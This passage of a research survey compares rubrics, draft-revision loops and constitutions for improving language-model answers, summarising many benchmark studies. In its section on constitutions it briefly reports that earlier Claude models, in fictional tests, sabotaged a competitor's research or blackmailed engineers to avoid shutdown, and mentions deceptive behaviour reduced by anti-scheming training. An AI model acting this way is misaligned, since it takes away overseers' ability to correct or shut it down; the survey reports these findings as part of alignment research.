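Besides using the generated criteria as rewards, Sheng and colleagues put them into the 8B model's prompt as hints, and its accuracy rose. On the AIME problems, the best result out of 16 attempts improved more than the average.

This is better evidence of improved reasoning than a higher rubric score, because the model got no credit for meeting the criteria. However, the model normally writes its criteria after reading an attempt at the problem. If it did so here, the hints included feedback on earlier work, which the model without hints didn't have. A fairer comparison would give that model an earlier attempt to read as well.

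### Letting the model write its own rubric

Yu and colleagues train a model to write a rubric from the question alone, with no earlier attempt to read, and then answer with that rubric in view, all in one reply. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and up to 5,000 example replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that had three parts:

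- how well the answer met a reference rubric from the training data, which the model never saw
- how well the answer met the model's own rubric
- whether the reply had the right format and a reasonable number of criteria, ideally ten

The third part stops the model from writing two or three trivial criteria and then meeting them all.

For comparison, the researchers trained one model to answer directly and another to think freely before answering. Each had its own set of example replies and was rewarded only according to the reference rubrics. The table gives average scores across three instruction-following tests (IFEval, IFBench and InfoBench). The untrained model averaged 46.2.

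| What the model does | Reward | After the examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | Reference rubric | 51.2 | 53.9 |
| Thinks freely, then answers | Reference rubric | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Writes a rubric, then answers | Reference rubric | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| Writes a rubric, then answers | Own rubric | 53.2 | 57.2 |
| Writes a rubric, then answers | Both | 53.2 | 57.9 |

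The full method beat free thinking by 3.9 points. About 2.8 points of that lead remained when the reward came only from the reference rubrics, so most of the advantage seems to come from writing a rubric first. The lead varied by test. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 59.7 to 65.6 percent. On IFBench, the full method scored 24.8 percent and free thinking 22.1, but the free-thinking model had also scored 24.8 before reinforcement learning.

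One IFEval prompt shows how a written rubric can help. The user asks for advice on writing a reflective essay about college. The advice must be in English, with all words capitalized, and no longer than 30 words. The free-thinking model listed these requirements and checked its draft against them. It concluded that the draft was short enough and capitalized, although neither was true. The model that wrote a rubric gave 16 words of advice in capital letters.

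Yu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rewarding the model for meeting its own rubric, which they say makes its answers more consistent with that rubric. Their evidence for this is weak. On IFBench, this consistency rose from 60.2 to 77.8 percent with both rewards, but it also rose to 75.1 percent with only the reward based on the reference rubrics.

The rubrics that helped the model write weren't always good for judging. A judge model was right 71.3 percent of the time with rubrics from the untrained model, but only 68.1 percent with rubrics from the model that had learned from its own rubrics alone. Yet the trained model followed instructions much better than the untrained one. A rubric can apparently help a model plan its own answer even if it is a poor standard for comparing other answers. This may be why self-written rubrics look more useful here than in *RubricBench*, where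 models used them to judge answers.

#### Advice from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends having the model write its own rubric, which requires no special training. In the example prompt, for building a web application from scratch, the model has to base the rubric on what makes such an application excellent and start again if the result doesn't get top marks in every category. The self-scoring prompt in OpenAI's troubleshooting guide is similar, but the model doesn't have to write the rubric and revises once instead of starting again.

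OpenAI reports that early users found that such prompts improved the output, but gives no measurements. The same guide does give figures for its advice to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it between requests, which raised the score on a customer-service benchmark from 73.9 to 78.2 percent. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* repeats the rubric prompt and says only that such instructions "can help".

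The results from Yu and colleagues don't fill this gap, because their model was trained on thousands of examples. Without training, the same model failed to follow the required format about 20 percent of the time. A stronger model may not need the examples, but it may also plan well enough without a written rubric. Contradictory criteria could even do harm, since OpenAI warns in the guide that GPT-5 wastes reasoning trying to reconcile conflicting instructions.

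### What could cause the gain

Criteria in the prompt could improve a model's score by giving it information it lacks or reminding it of requirements it would otherwise neglect. They could also narrow its search for a solution, or simply make its answer longer.

New information probably explains some of the gain that Rezaei and colleagues measured. The beriberi rubric names the disease, and a chemistry rubric requires the term "chelate ring". A model that doesn't know these facts can copy them. But the prompts contained all the criteria at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from such items. Yu and colleagues' model writes its own rubric at test time, using no outside information, and still does better than the model that thinks freely. A rubric can therefore help without adding new information, although this gain was only 3.9 points, compared with 31 to 46 points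 for ready-made rubrics on different tests.

There is better evidence that criteria work as reminders. The general criteria that Yang and colleagues use contain no facts about the patient or the disease. GPT-5 is presumably already able to ask for missing information, but it may not do so unless the prompt mentions it. Results from self-written rubrics also support this explanation. When Yu and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for writing enough criteria, the average number on a test of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria that its answers met fell from 50.1 to 45.6 percent. On IFEval, where the prompt already states the requirements, the score fell by less than a point. But the shorter rubrics also gave the model less detailed feedback during training, so the loss of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

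A criterion that favors one method could help by narrowing the search. In the problem about years with consecutive digits, a model that counts permutations from the start has fewer chances to miss a case. If this were the main effect, a model's 16 attempts should become more alike, and the best of them should improve less than the average. Sheng and colleagues found the opposite on AIME and suggest that the hints led the model to explore more. The result doesn't rule out narrowing, because the criteria might also have directed the model to one good method it would otherwise rarely have tried.

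Answer length is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for the largest gains. An answer to the beriberi question has to be long to meet all 23 criteria, and the model is also prompted to be thorough. Rezaei and colleagues don't report answer lengths for that comparison, so readers can't tell whether the answers were better or just longer. Length is less likely to explain Yu and colleagues' result, because their model wrote an average of 231 tokens (words or pieces of words) before its answer, compared with 401 for the free-thinking model. Yang and colleagues also report that their criteria didn't lengthen responses, but their finding is about models trained with the criteria as rewards.

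A longer answer can meet more criteria and still be less reliable. Rezaei and colleagues trained one model to imitate the way it answers medical questions when given the rubric. After this training, the model made more factual claims per answer, and a larger share of them were false.

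## Having the model revise a draft against the criteria

With the criteria in the prompt, a model has to anticipate its mistakes. If it writes a draft first, the model or a judge can look for mistakes in the draft. This takes more calls to the model, and a revision can make a correct answer wrong.

### The steps of the loop

Most methods follow the same five steps. The table applies them to the earlier calculus question.

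| Step | What happens | What differs between methods |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The model leaves the limits at 0 and 2 and gets (e² − 1)/2 | Whether the model has already seen the criteria |
| Check | A judge finds that the draft fails the criteria on the limits and the final value | Whether the same model, another model or a tool does the checking |
| Feedback | The model learns that its solution should change the limits to 0 and 4 | Whether the feedback covers all criteria or only the failed ones, and whether it suggests a fix |
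| Revision | The model rewrites the solution and gets (e⁴ − 1)/2 | Whether the model sees only its latest draft or all of them |
| Stopping | The judge finds that the answer meets all four criteria | Whether the judge, the model or a fixed number of rounds ends the loop |

### Revising without a rubric

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early version, has one model write an answer, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments, for up to four rounds. It uses no rubric and no separate judge. The prompts include examples of feedback that points to a specific flaw and suggests a change. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, and the feedback recommends the formula N(N + 1)/2. The model sees all its earlier drafts and comments so that it can avoid repeating a mistake.

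The researchers tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. These are four of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share of direct comparisons won | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
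| Solving math word problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Math scores barely improved because the models rarely detected their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the math problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. With outside feedback on whether an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Self-Refine also gave the model some guidance. In conversation tasks, its feedback covered named qualities that work much like criteria, such as how engaging a reply was and how well it showed understanding of the user. Generic feedback helped less than specific feedback. When asked to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

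Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, challenged the idea that this kind of loop improves reasoning. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell for all four models:

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
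| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo ended up with only three fewer correct answers on its sample of 200 questions, but its accuracy also fell with two other wordings of the request to review its answers. Some of the largest drops were on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round of review. The wrong options often looked relevant, and asking the model to review its answer made it more likely to choose them.

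A little arithmetic explains why revision can hurt a model that is usually right. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, f the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a correct one. The share of correct answers after revision is

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

so revision helps only if (1 − p)f is greater than p·b. GPT-4 starts at 95.5 percent. Even if revision fixed half of its wrong answers, this would add only 2.25 points, and spoiling 2.4 percent of its correct answers would cancel the gain. As a model gets stronger, the check has to become more reliable for the loop to keep helping.

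Huang and colleagues also ran the loop with an answer key that stopped it as soon as the model was right. This made b zero, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the math problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. They argue that such results are weak evidence of self-correction, since anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model. Earlier studies that reported large gains had used answer keys the same way. The same objection applies to a rubric with a factual criterion, because a judge given the final value can also signal when to stop.

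Revising a draft also takes extra calls to the model, so the result should be better than what a simpler method achieves with the same number of calls. In a related test, Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each math problem. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, accuracy was 83.0 percent, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent.

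These models all date from 2023, and some newer models can correct themselves in mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, improved by 13.4 points on AIME 2024 without any feedback, which is about four of the 30 problems. On their own benchmark, which covers many fields, it gained only 0.8 points.

### Stating the requirement in the first prompt

One of the large gains in *Self-Refine* was on a task where the model writes a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't clearly require the model to include all of them. In the feedback step, the model was told to identify any that were missing, so the requirement became clear only then.

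To test this, they added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph with all the concepts. The table shows the share of concepts ChatGPT included.

| First prompt | First answer | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original, repeated by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With the requirement stated | 81.8% | 75.1% |

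The clearer prompt did better with one call than the loop did with seven, and adding the loop to that prompt made the result worse. This is a single task with an old model, and the requirement takes only one sentence to state. A rubric with ten detailed criteria may be harder to satisfy on the first attempt, so revising a draft could help more there. Still, a fair test of revision has to include a model that sees the same criteria from the start. Otherwise, the gain may come from the criteria rather than the revision.

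### The whole checklist or only the failed items

*RefineBench* compares different kinds of feedback in the most detail. Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns on each problem, including the draft. An answer passes only if the judge, GPT-4.1, marks every checklist item as met.

Without guidance, the model is told only to keep refining its answer or to stop if nothing is left to improve. From the first turn to the fifth, the share of problems passed changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points, and it fell for 20 of the 34 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest scores, rose only from 29.5 to 31.3 percent, and GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 29.1 percent.

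Lee and colleagues then gave two of the models the whole checklist at the second turn, without saying which items the draft had failed. In a third version, each model received only the failed items, reworded as requests such as "The response should accurately...". The table gives the percentage of problems passed.

| Help with revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn 5 | LLaMA-3.1-70B, turn 2 | LLaMA-3.1-70B, turn 5 |
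|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Whole checklist | 70.7 | 75.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Failed items only | 76.4 | 94.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

The drafts had passed 29.5 and 4.7 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing the criteria. At turn five, both models score about 44 points higher with the whole checklist than when revising without help, even though Gemini starts almost 25 points higher.

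Telling the model which checklist items it failed, rather than giving it the whole checklist, makes little difference in the first revision. Gemini scores 5.7 points higher with the failed items, while LLaMA scores slightly higher with the whole checklist. But between the second and fifth turns, the failed items raise Gemini's score by 18 points and LLaMA's by 27, compared with 5 and 3 for the whole checklist. By the end, Gemini scores 19 points higher with the failed items than with the whole checklist, and LLaMA scores 22 points higher.

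A likely reason is that the first revision fixes the problems a model can recognize by comparing its draft with the checklist. The remaining problems are items the model wrongly thinks it has met, and rereading the same list doesn't help much in finding them. A judge can point them out. It also prevents changes to finished answers, since it has nothing to send back when an answer meets every item. When the model gets the whole checklist instead of a judge's feedback, it decides for itself whether to keep revising, and LLaMA's score fell from 49.5 percent at the third turn to 48.2 percent at the fifth.

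None of the models received the checklist together with the question, so the comparison doesn't settle the earlier question about the first prompt. Gemini might have reached 70 percent in a single attempt if it had seen the criteria from the start. The results show that a checklist helps a model improve its draft, but they don't show that the model needed to write a draft first.

#### How far to trust the scores

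The strict measure makes the improvement look larger. Gemini's drafts already met 72.5 percent of the checklist items, so many failing answers missed only a few. With feedback on the failed items, the share of items met rose to 98.4 percent, a gain of 26 points, compared with 65 on the strict measure.

The judge also makes mistakes, and repeated rounds can turn these into higher scores even if the answer doesn't get better. GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 90 of 100 sampled verdicts. An item it wrongly passes drops out of the feedback and still counts toward the final score, while the model gets another chance to satisfy any item it wrongly fails. Having a different judge grade the final answers would show how large this effect is.

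The checklist can also give away part of the solution. Lee and colleagues print the checklists for seven problems with one exact answer. Only the checklist for the ecology problem mentioned earlier states the answer, but several others reveal the method. In one problem, a marble jumps at random along a row of bins until it reaches a portal in one bin or a torch in the next, and the model has to find the probability that the marble escapes through the portal. The checklist reveals that this probability is linear or constant on the stretches away from those two bins, which is the key step in the reference solution. In a programming problem, the model has to find the running time of the fastest possible program, and the checklist describes the shortcuts such a program would use.

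In these cases, feedback on a failed item can work like a hint about the method. Seven examples are too few to estimate how often this happens in the full benchmark.

#### Half of the feedback

In another experiment, the models received feedback on only half of the checklist items. They fixed what the feedback mentioned but had trouble with the rest. So the feedback didn't prompt them to reconsider the whole answer.

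This matters because real rubrics are incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that generated rubrics missed about half or more of the human-written criteria, so a model could satisfy every item and still fall well short of what an expert requires.

#### Small models and large ones

Small models make less use of feedback. These are the percentages of problems that several models passed when they received the failed items:

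| Model | Draft | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | 0.5 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 2.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 98.4 |

The smallest models often can't correct a mistake even when they know what is wrong. Model size doesn't explain every result, though. GPT-5's drafts were among the best, but it finished well below Claude Opus 4.1. The limit of 10,000 tokens per answer may have cut off some of GPT-5's longer responses. Such cutoffs would also fit the fact that its drafts passed more problems than GPT-4.1's but met fewer checklist items on average (53.4 percent compared with 67.9).

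The newest models in the benchmark date from 2025. Current models probably write better drafts, which leaves less room for improvement, and they may also be better at finding their own mistakes.

### A rubric for programs that use tools

Some newer evidence comes from agents that write programs to call tools, such as a program that searches for flights and books a hotel. Many mistakes in these programs cause no error message. The program finishes with the wrong result, perhaps because it passed a tool the wrong kind of value. If it has already booked the wrong hotel, it may be too late to fix the mistake.

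LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, therefore check the program before anyone runs it. A model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a rubric for that particular task. It needs no reference answer. The criteria concern four things:

- whether the program uses the right tools
- whether it calls each tool with the right arguments
- whether it takes values from the task or from earlier tool results, instead of inventing them
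- whether its output has the required form

The same model then acts as the judge. It marks each criterion as passed or failed, suggests fixes, and scores the program from 1 to 10. A program that leaves out a required step can't score above 4, and one with another critical error can't score above 7. The model uses this feedback to rewrite the program, fixing the critical errors first. In one example, the draft gives a hotel-booking tool a preference it doesn't accept, and the judge suggests filtering the results afterward.

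The experiment tested the method on M3ToolEval, a benchmark of tasks that require several tools. The score is the percentage of programs that produce the correct result, so the model gets no credit for satisfying its own rubric. The fixed rubric in the table uses the same general criteria for every task.

| Model | One attempt | Self-Refine | Fixed rubric | Task-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
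| GPT-4.1-mini | 64 | 60 | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 62 | 75 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 66 | 60 | 78 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50 | 71 | 73 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46 | 67 | 76 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| Average | 62 | 64 | 78 | 86 |

Self-Refine did worse than a single attempt on five of the seven models, though Gemma and Qwen gained about 20 points from it. The weakness of unguided revision isn't limited to old models, since the last three models in the table date from 2026. The task-specific rubric worked best for every model. On average, the fixed rubric gave most of the same gain over Self-Refine, which suggests that having a list of things to check matters more than fitting the list to the task.

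LeVine and colleagues also tested other uses of the extra computation. When a model wrote five programs and used the task-specific rubric only to pick the best one, the average was 69 percent, so the rubric is more useful for repairing a program than for choosing among several. A method that ran the program and revised it after errors reached 74 percent, but it missed many mistakes because they didn't raise an error.

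These comparisons rule out extra attempts as the main cause of the gain. They don't fully separate the effect of revising from the effect of seeing the criteria early, because the published algorithm gives the model the rubric from the first round and the main comparison doesn't include a model that gets the rubric but writes only once.

A model that judges its own work might approve it regardless of quality. To check this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge programs written by GPT-4.1. The success rate was 86.1 percent, compared with 85.2 percent when GPT-4.1 judged its own. Using a judge from another company made little difference, though the check covered only one pair of models.

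#### Less help for stronger models

The models scored between 46 and 74 percent with one attempt, and between 84 and 88 percent with the task-specific rubric. Weak models gained the most. Qwen3.6-27B rose by 38 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 14. In *RefineBench*, by contrast, the whole checklist added about the same number of points for a weak model and a strong one.

The difference may come from the source of the criteria. The *RefineBench* checklists draw on reference answers, so they can include information that even a strong model lacks. The tool rubrics contain only what a model could work out from the task and the documentation, and a strong model may already do this without being asked. When LeVine and colleagues removed the rules about choosing the right tool, GPT-4.1-mini lost 15.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 1.2, which is within the margin of error. A ceiling could also explain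 part of the pattern, if no rubric helps with the remaining tasks.

#### When the documentation is wrong

The method depends on accurate documentation. LeVine and colleagues tested GPT-4o with shortened tool descriptions and with descriptions that misnamed the tools' parameters.

| Documentation | One attempt | Task-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Half of each description missing | 36.5% | 55.0% |
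| Wrong parameter names | 60.0% | 42.1% |

Missing information in the documentation made both methods worse, but the rubric still helped. Wrong information made the rubric harmful, because the model copied the wrong names into its criteria and then rewrote correct programs to match them. The rubric score measures only whether a program agrees with the documentation, so a program can score perfectly and still be wrong.

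The method also made little difference on API-Bank, a benchmark where most tasks need a single tool call. This makes sense, since these tasks offer few chances to connect tools incorrectly.

### A checker that looks things up

A judge that only reads an answer may not be able to tell whether its facts are right. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the judge access to the web. Their system, DeepVerifier, reviews the work of research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching many sources.

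Two annotators compared failed attempts by such agents with human solutions and recorded 555 errors. The researchers sorted these into 13 types, and the most common problems were in finding the right sources. DeepVerifier uses this list of error types as its rubric. It summarizes what the agent did, looks for signs of the listed errors, and writes up to three questions about the most doubtful claims. A second agent looks up the answers. A judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4, and the research agent tries again if the score is 1 or 2.

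Checking specific claims is easier than solving the whole problem again. On questions that require web browsing, DeepVerifier caught 71 percent of the wrong answers. A version that could search but didn't break the problem into smaller questions caught 48 percent, and one that couldn't look anything up caught 14 percent.

The loop improved accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, from about 52 to 60 percent for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 13 more correct answers out of 165. GPT-4.1 gained at most 3 points. Both models date from early 2025. The feedback may include the correct answer if the checker finds it, so some of the improvement comes from the extra research rather than the rubric.

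### Deciding when to stop

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepVerifier's accuracy on GAIA peaked around the fourth round and then fell by about a point. It fell because the checker also rejects correct answers, which made up a quarter of its rejections in testing. The agent fixes many wrong answers in the first rounds, but the rest are harder to fix, and the checker keeps rejecting some correct ones. In the earlier formula, f falls quickly while b stays above zero.

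Random variation also affects the results. On a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41 to 47 percent after two rounds, then fell back to 41 after three. Picking the best round afterward therefore overstates the benefit, because a user has to choose when to stop without knowing the results.

The methods use different rules:

| Method | What ends the loop early | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) | A stop signal in the model's own feedback | Four revisions |
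| Unguided revision in *RefineBench* (Lee and colleagues) | The model reports that nothing is left to refine | Five turns |
| RubricRefine (LeVine and colleagues) | A score of 10, or two rounds in a row without a new best score | Five rounds |
| DeepVerifier (Wan and colleagues) | A score of 3 or 4 out of 4 | Ten rounds of feedback |

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another option, which is to stop when answer quality levels off. Criteria can also help an agent decide when it has enough information to start writing. Chen and colleagues describe DuMate, a research system that writes new criteria at each stage and uses them to judge whether it can stop searching.

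Letting the model decide when to stop revising works poorly if it can't recognize its mistakes. In *RefineBench*, most models stopped unguided revision at the third or fourth turn, although even the best had passed less than a third of the problems. Forcing them to continue might not have helped, since the models that continued longer tended to score lower, and DeepSeek-R1 got worse as it went on. Its reasoning became 69.7 percent shorter after the first turn, and it mostly confirmed what it had already written. Between the second and third turns, it lost more than twice as many correct items as it gained.

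A rubric score gives a clearer signal if a high score means that the answer is right. Of the programs by Gemma-4-26B that scored 10, 87 percent worked. The model's lower scores were much less reliable, but this mattered little because only a 10 ended the loop. About 90 percent of tasks reached their final score within two rounds. If no program scores 10, RubricRefine uses the highest-scoring one, which limits the damage from a bad revision. Self-Refine normally returns the latest version, even if an earlier one was better.

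Anthropic's outcomes feature, described earlier, defaults to three rounds, which fits the evidence that most gains come early. Even a separate grader can reject correct work or approve an answer that meets a faulty criterion, and more rounds give it more chances to make either mistake.

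## How constitutions and general principles compare with rubrics

A constitution is a set of general principles that people write once and use for all questions, whereas they have to write a new rubric for each question. One principle might be to prefer the less harmful of two replies. AI companies use constitutions mainly to make models safe and honest, so most of the evidence comes from harmful requests rather than problems with a correct answer.

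### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they prompt it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises strongly against the plan.

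Each principle is a pair of such prompts, one for the critique and one for the revision. The constitution has 16 principles, many of them similar, and the system picks one at random for each revision, regardless of the question or what is wrong with the draft.

The researchers collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 harmful prompts. They trained a new model on the revised replies and ordinary helpful ones, leaving out the critiques and principles. In a second stage, a model used a principle to pick the better of two replies. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores for replies as the reward in reinforcement learning.

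Bai and colleagues scored drafts and revisions with preference models trained on human choices. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious to a reader. Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable.

The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness. Each revision used a single principle, so a longer constitution gave the model more variety across revisions but no extra guidance on any one draft. The result therefore doesn't show that one criterion would work as well as ten in a rubric.

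In another experiment, the researchers had models revise their drafts without writing a critique first. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they did write a critique, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts.

The experiment removed only the written critique, and both versions still told the model what kind of content to remove. The large models did not need the critique, but they may have needed the principle as much as smaller ones did, so the result does not show that guidance stops mattering as models grow. The experiment also compared separate models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model.

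*Beyond Preferences* (2026) keeps the critique but makes it more like a rubric. In the prompts it describes, the model checks a reply against one principle, lists the required changes briefly, and then revises the reply using only that list. The list is like the failed items of a rubric, except that the model has to find the failures without knowing what a correct answer contains.

### Training with the principles in the prompt

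A model can also read the principles before it answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wrote 16 principles, on matters such as ethics, candor and step-by-step reasoning, and five examples of how to apply them, then gave these to LLaMA-65B, a Meta model that had not been trained as an assistant.

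The model first notes which principles apply and then answers. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025, but the model's knowledge ends in 2021. The model notes the principles on helpfulness, candor and outdated knowledge, then explains that it can't know.

Next, the researchers removed the principles, examples and notes, and trained the same model on the remaining questions and answers, which made each prompt more than 1,700 tokens shorter. They report that the trained model beat the prompted one on alignment benchmarks. Their main results, however, compare it with the original LLaMA-65B. On a test of choosing the better of two replies, accuracy rose from 71 to 91 percent for harmlessness, but from 83 to 86 percent for helpfulness and from 72 to 74 percent for honesty. One set of principles can help much more with some qualities than with others.

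OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a related method for models that reason before they answer. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI puts the safety policy for a category of requests in the prompt, and the model reasons about the policy before answering.
2. A judge that can see the policy filters the answers.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
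4. The model goes through reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge that can see the policy.

Sun and colleagues delete the model's notes, but OpenAI keeps the reasoning, which refers to the policy, so the model learns what the policy contains as well as how to behave. In one example, a user sends an encoded message asking how a porn site can take payments that the police can't trace. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

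OpenAI reports that o1 was better than the earlier models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show whether the training works better than putting the policy in o1's prompt at test time.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies the method with a strong model as teacher and a weaker one as student. Among teachers with the policies in their prompts, larger ones gave fewer harmful answers. This may be because larger models are better at using a policy, but they might also have given fewer harmful answers without one.

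### Giving the policy at test time

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, put an organization's policy in the prompt instead of training the model on it, because training takes time and money and the policy may change often. Their benchmark has five scenarios, including stories for children and travel planning. Each scenario has 300 prompts and about 20 written requirements, roughly half of them about safety. These requirements are more specific than a constitution, but they don't have to be rewritten for each question.

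A reply that breaks any safety requirement scores 0. Any other reply gets 0.3 points plus 0.7 times the share of the other relevant requirements that it meets. For example, a safe story that meets six of ten other relevant requirements scores 0.72.

With the requirements in its prompt, the open model Qwen3-14B averaged 51.0 percent. It reached 62.9 percent when it followed a procedure of reasoning first about helpfulness, then safety, then all the requirements together. Some of this gain may come from longer reasoning, since switching on the model's thinking mode also helped. The model had the same requirements in both cases, so the result shows that using them carefully helps, but not how much the requirements themselves add. The judge graded the replies on the same requirements the model had seen, as in most of the rubric experiments.

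*SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can tell if content breaks a written policy. Models did better when the system split the policy into separate rules and checked each one, in effect using the policy as a checklist. This helped most when the rules interacted. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 mainly on complex policies, and less when each rule could be applied independently.

### How AI companies use these documents now

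Anthropic used an earlier constitution in the two training stages that Bai and colleagues describe, and replaced it in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution*. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the new document relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the new constitution to create training data and rank replies.

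*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how a constitution can improve training data. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models sometimes sabotaged a competitor's research or blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. To prevent this, the researchers created conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts a reply, then reads the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit it.

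A model trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved in about 1 percent of the tests, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. As with a rubric, the model revises its draft against a written text, and this text is relevant to the question rather than picked at random from a list. But the experiment removed both the rewriting and the constitution's text at once, so the benefit could come partly from having a second attempt.

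The researchers also trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, and the improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so the result doesn't show what would happen under rewards for correct answers. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, deliberative alignment made OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models much less deceptive, but later training to improve their capabilities weakened the effect. Both results concern principles trained into the weights, so they don't show how much a model gains from having those principles in its prompt.

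OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The Spec begins with broad goals, but OpenAI wants its models to follow the more detailed principles, along with instructions from developers and users, rather than independently pursue a goal like benefiting humanity. LLMBase, a website about language models, reports that the Spec also includes rubrics and worked examples for unclear cases, so it combines general principles with specific criteria.

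Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec. In earlier generations, models that reason before answering complied more than those that don't. Part of the improvement over time is unsurprising because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) mentions Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers derived its principles from the values in Switzerland's constitution.

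The table compares these approaches with rubrics.

| Approach | Who writes the text | Specific to the question? | What it reveals about the answer | What researchers measure | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric at test time | An expert or a model, often with a reference answer | Yes | Often the method, sometimes the final answer | Criteria met or correct answers | No |
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | Researchers | No | What kinds of content to avoid | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Yes |
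| Principle-driven self-alignment (Sun and colleagues) | Researchers | No, but the model chooses which principles apply | What qualities a good answer has | Truthfulness, and choices between two replies | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | The company | No, but it fits the category of request | Whether to refuse, and how | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Yes |
| Policy at test time (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Researchers, with help from a model | No, but it fits the scenario | Safety limits, content and format | Requirements met | No |

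### A principle and a rubric for the same question

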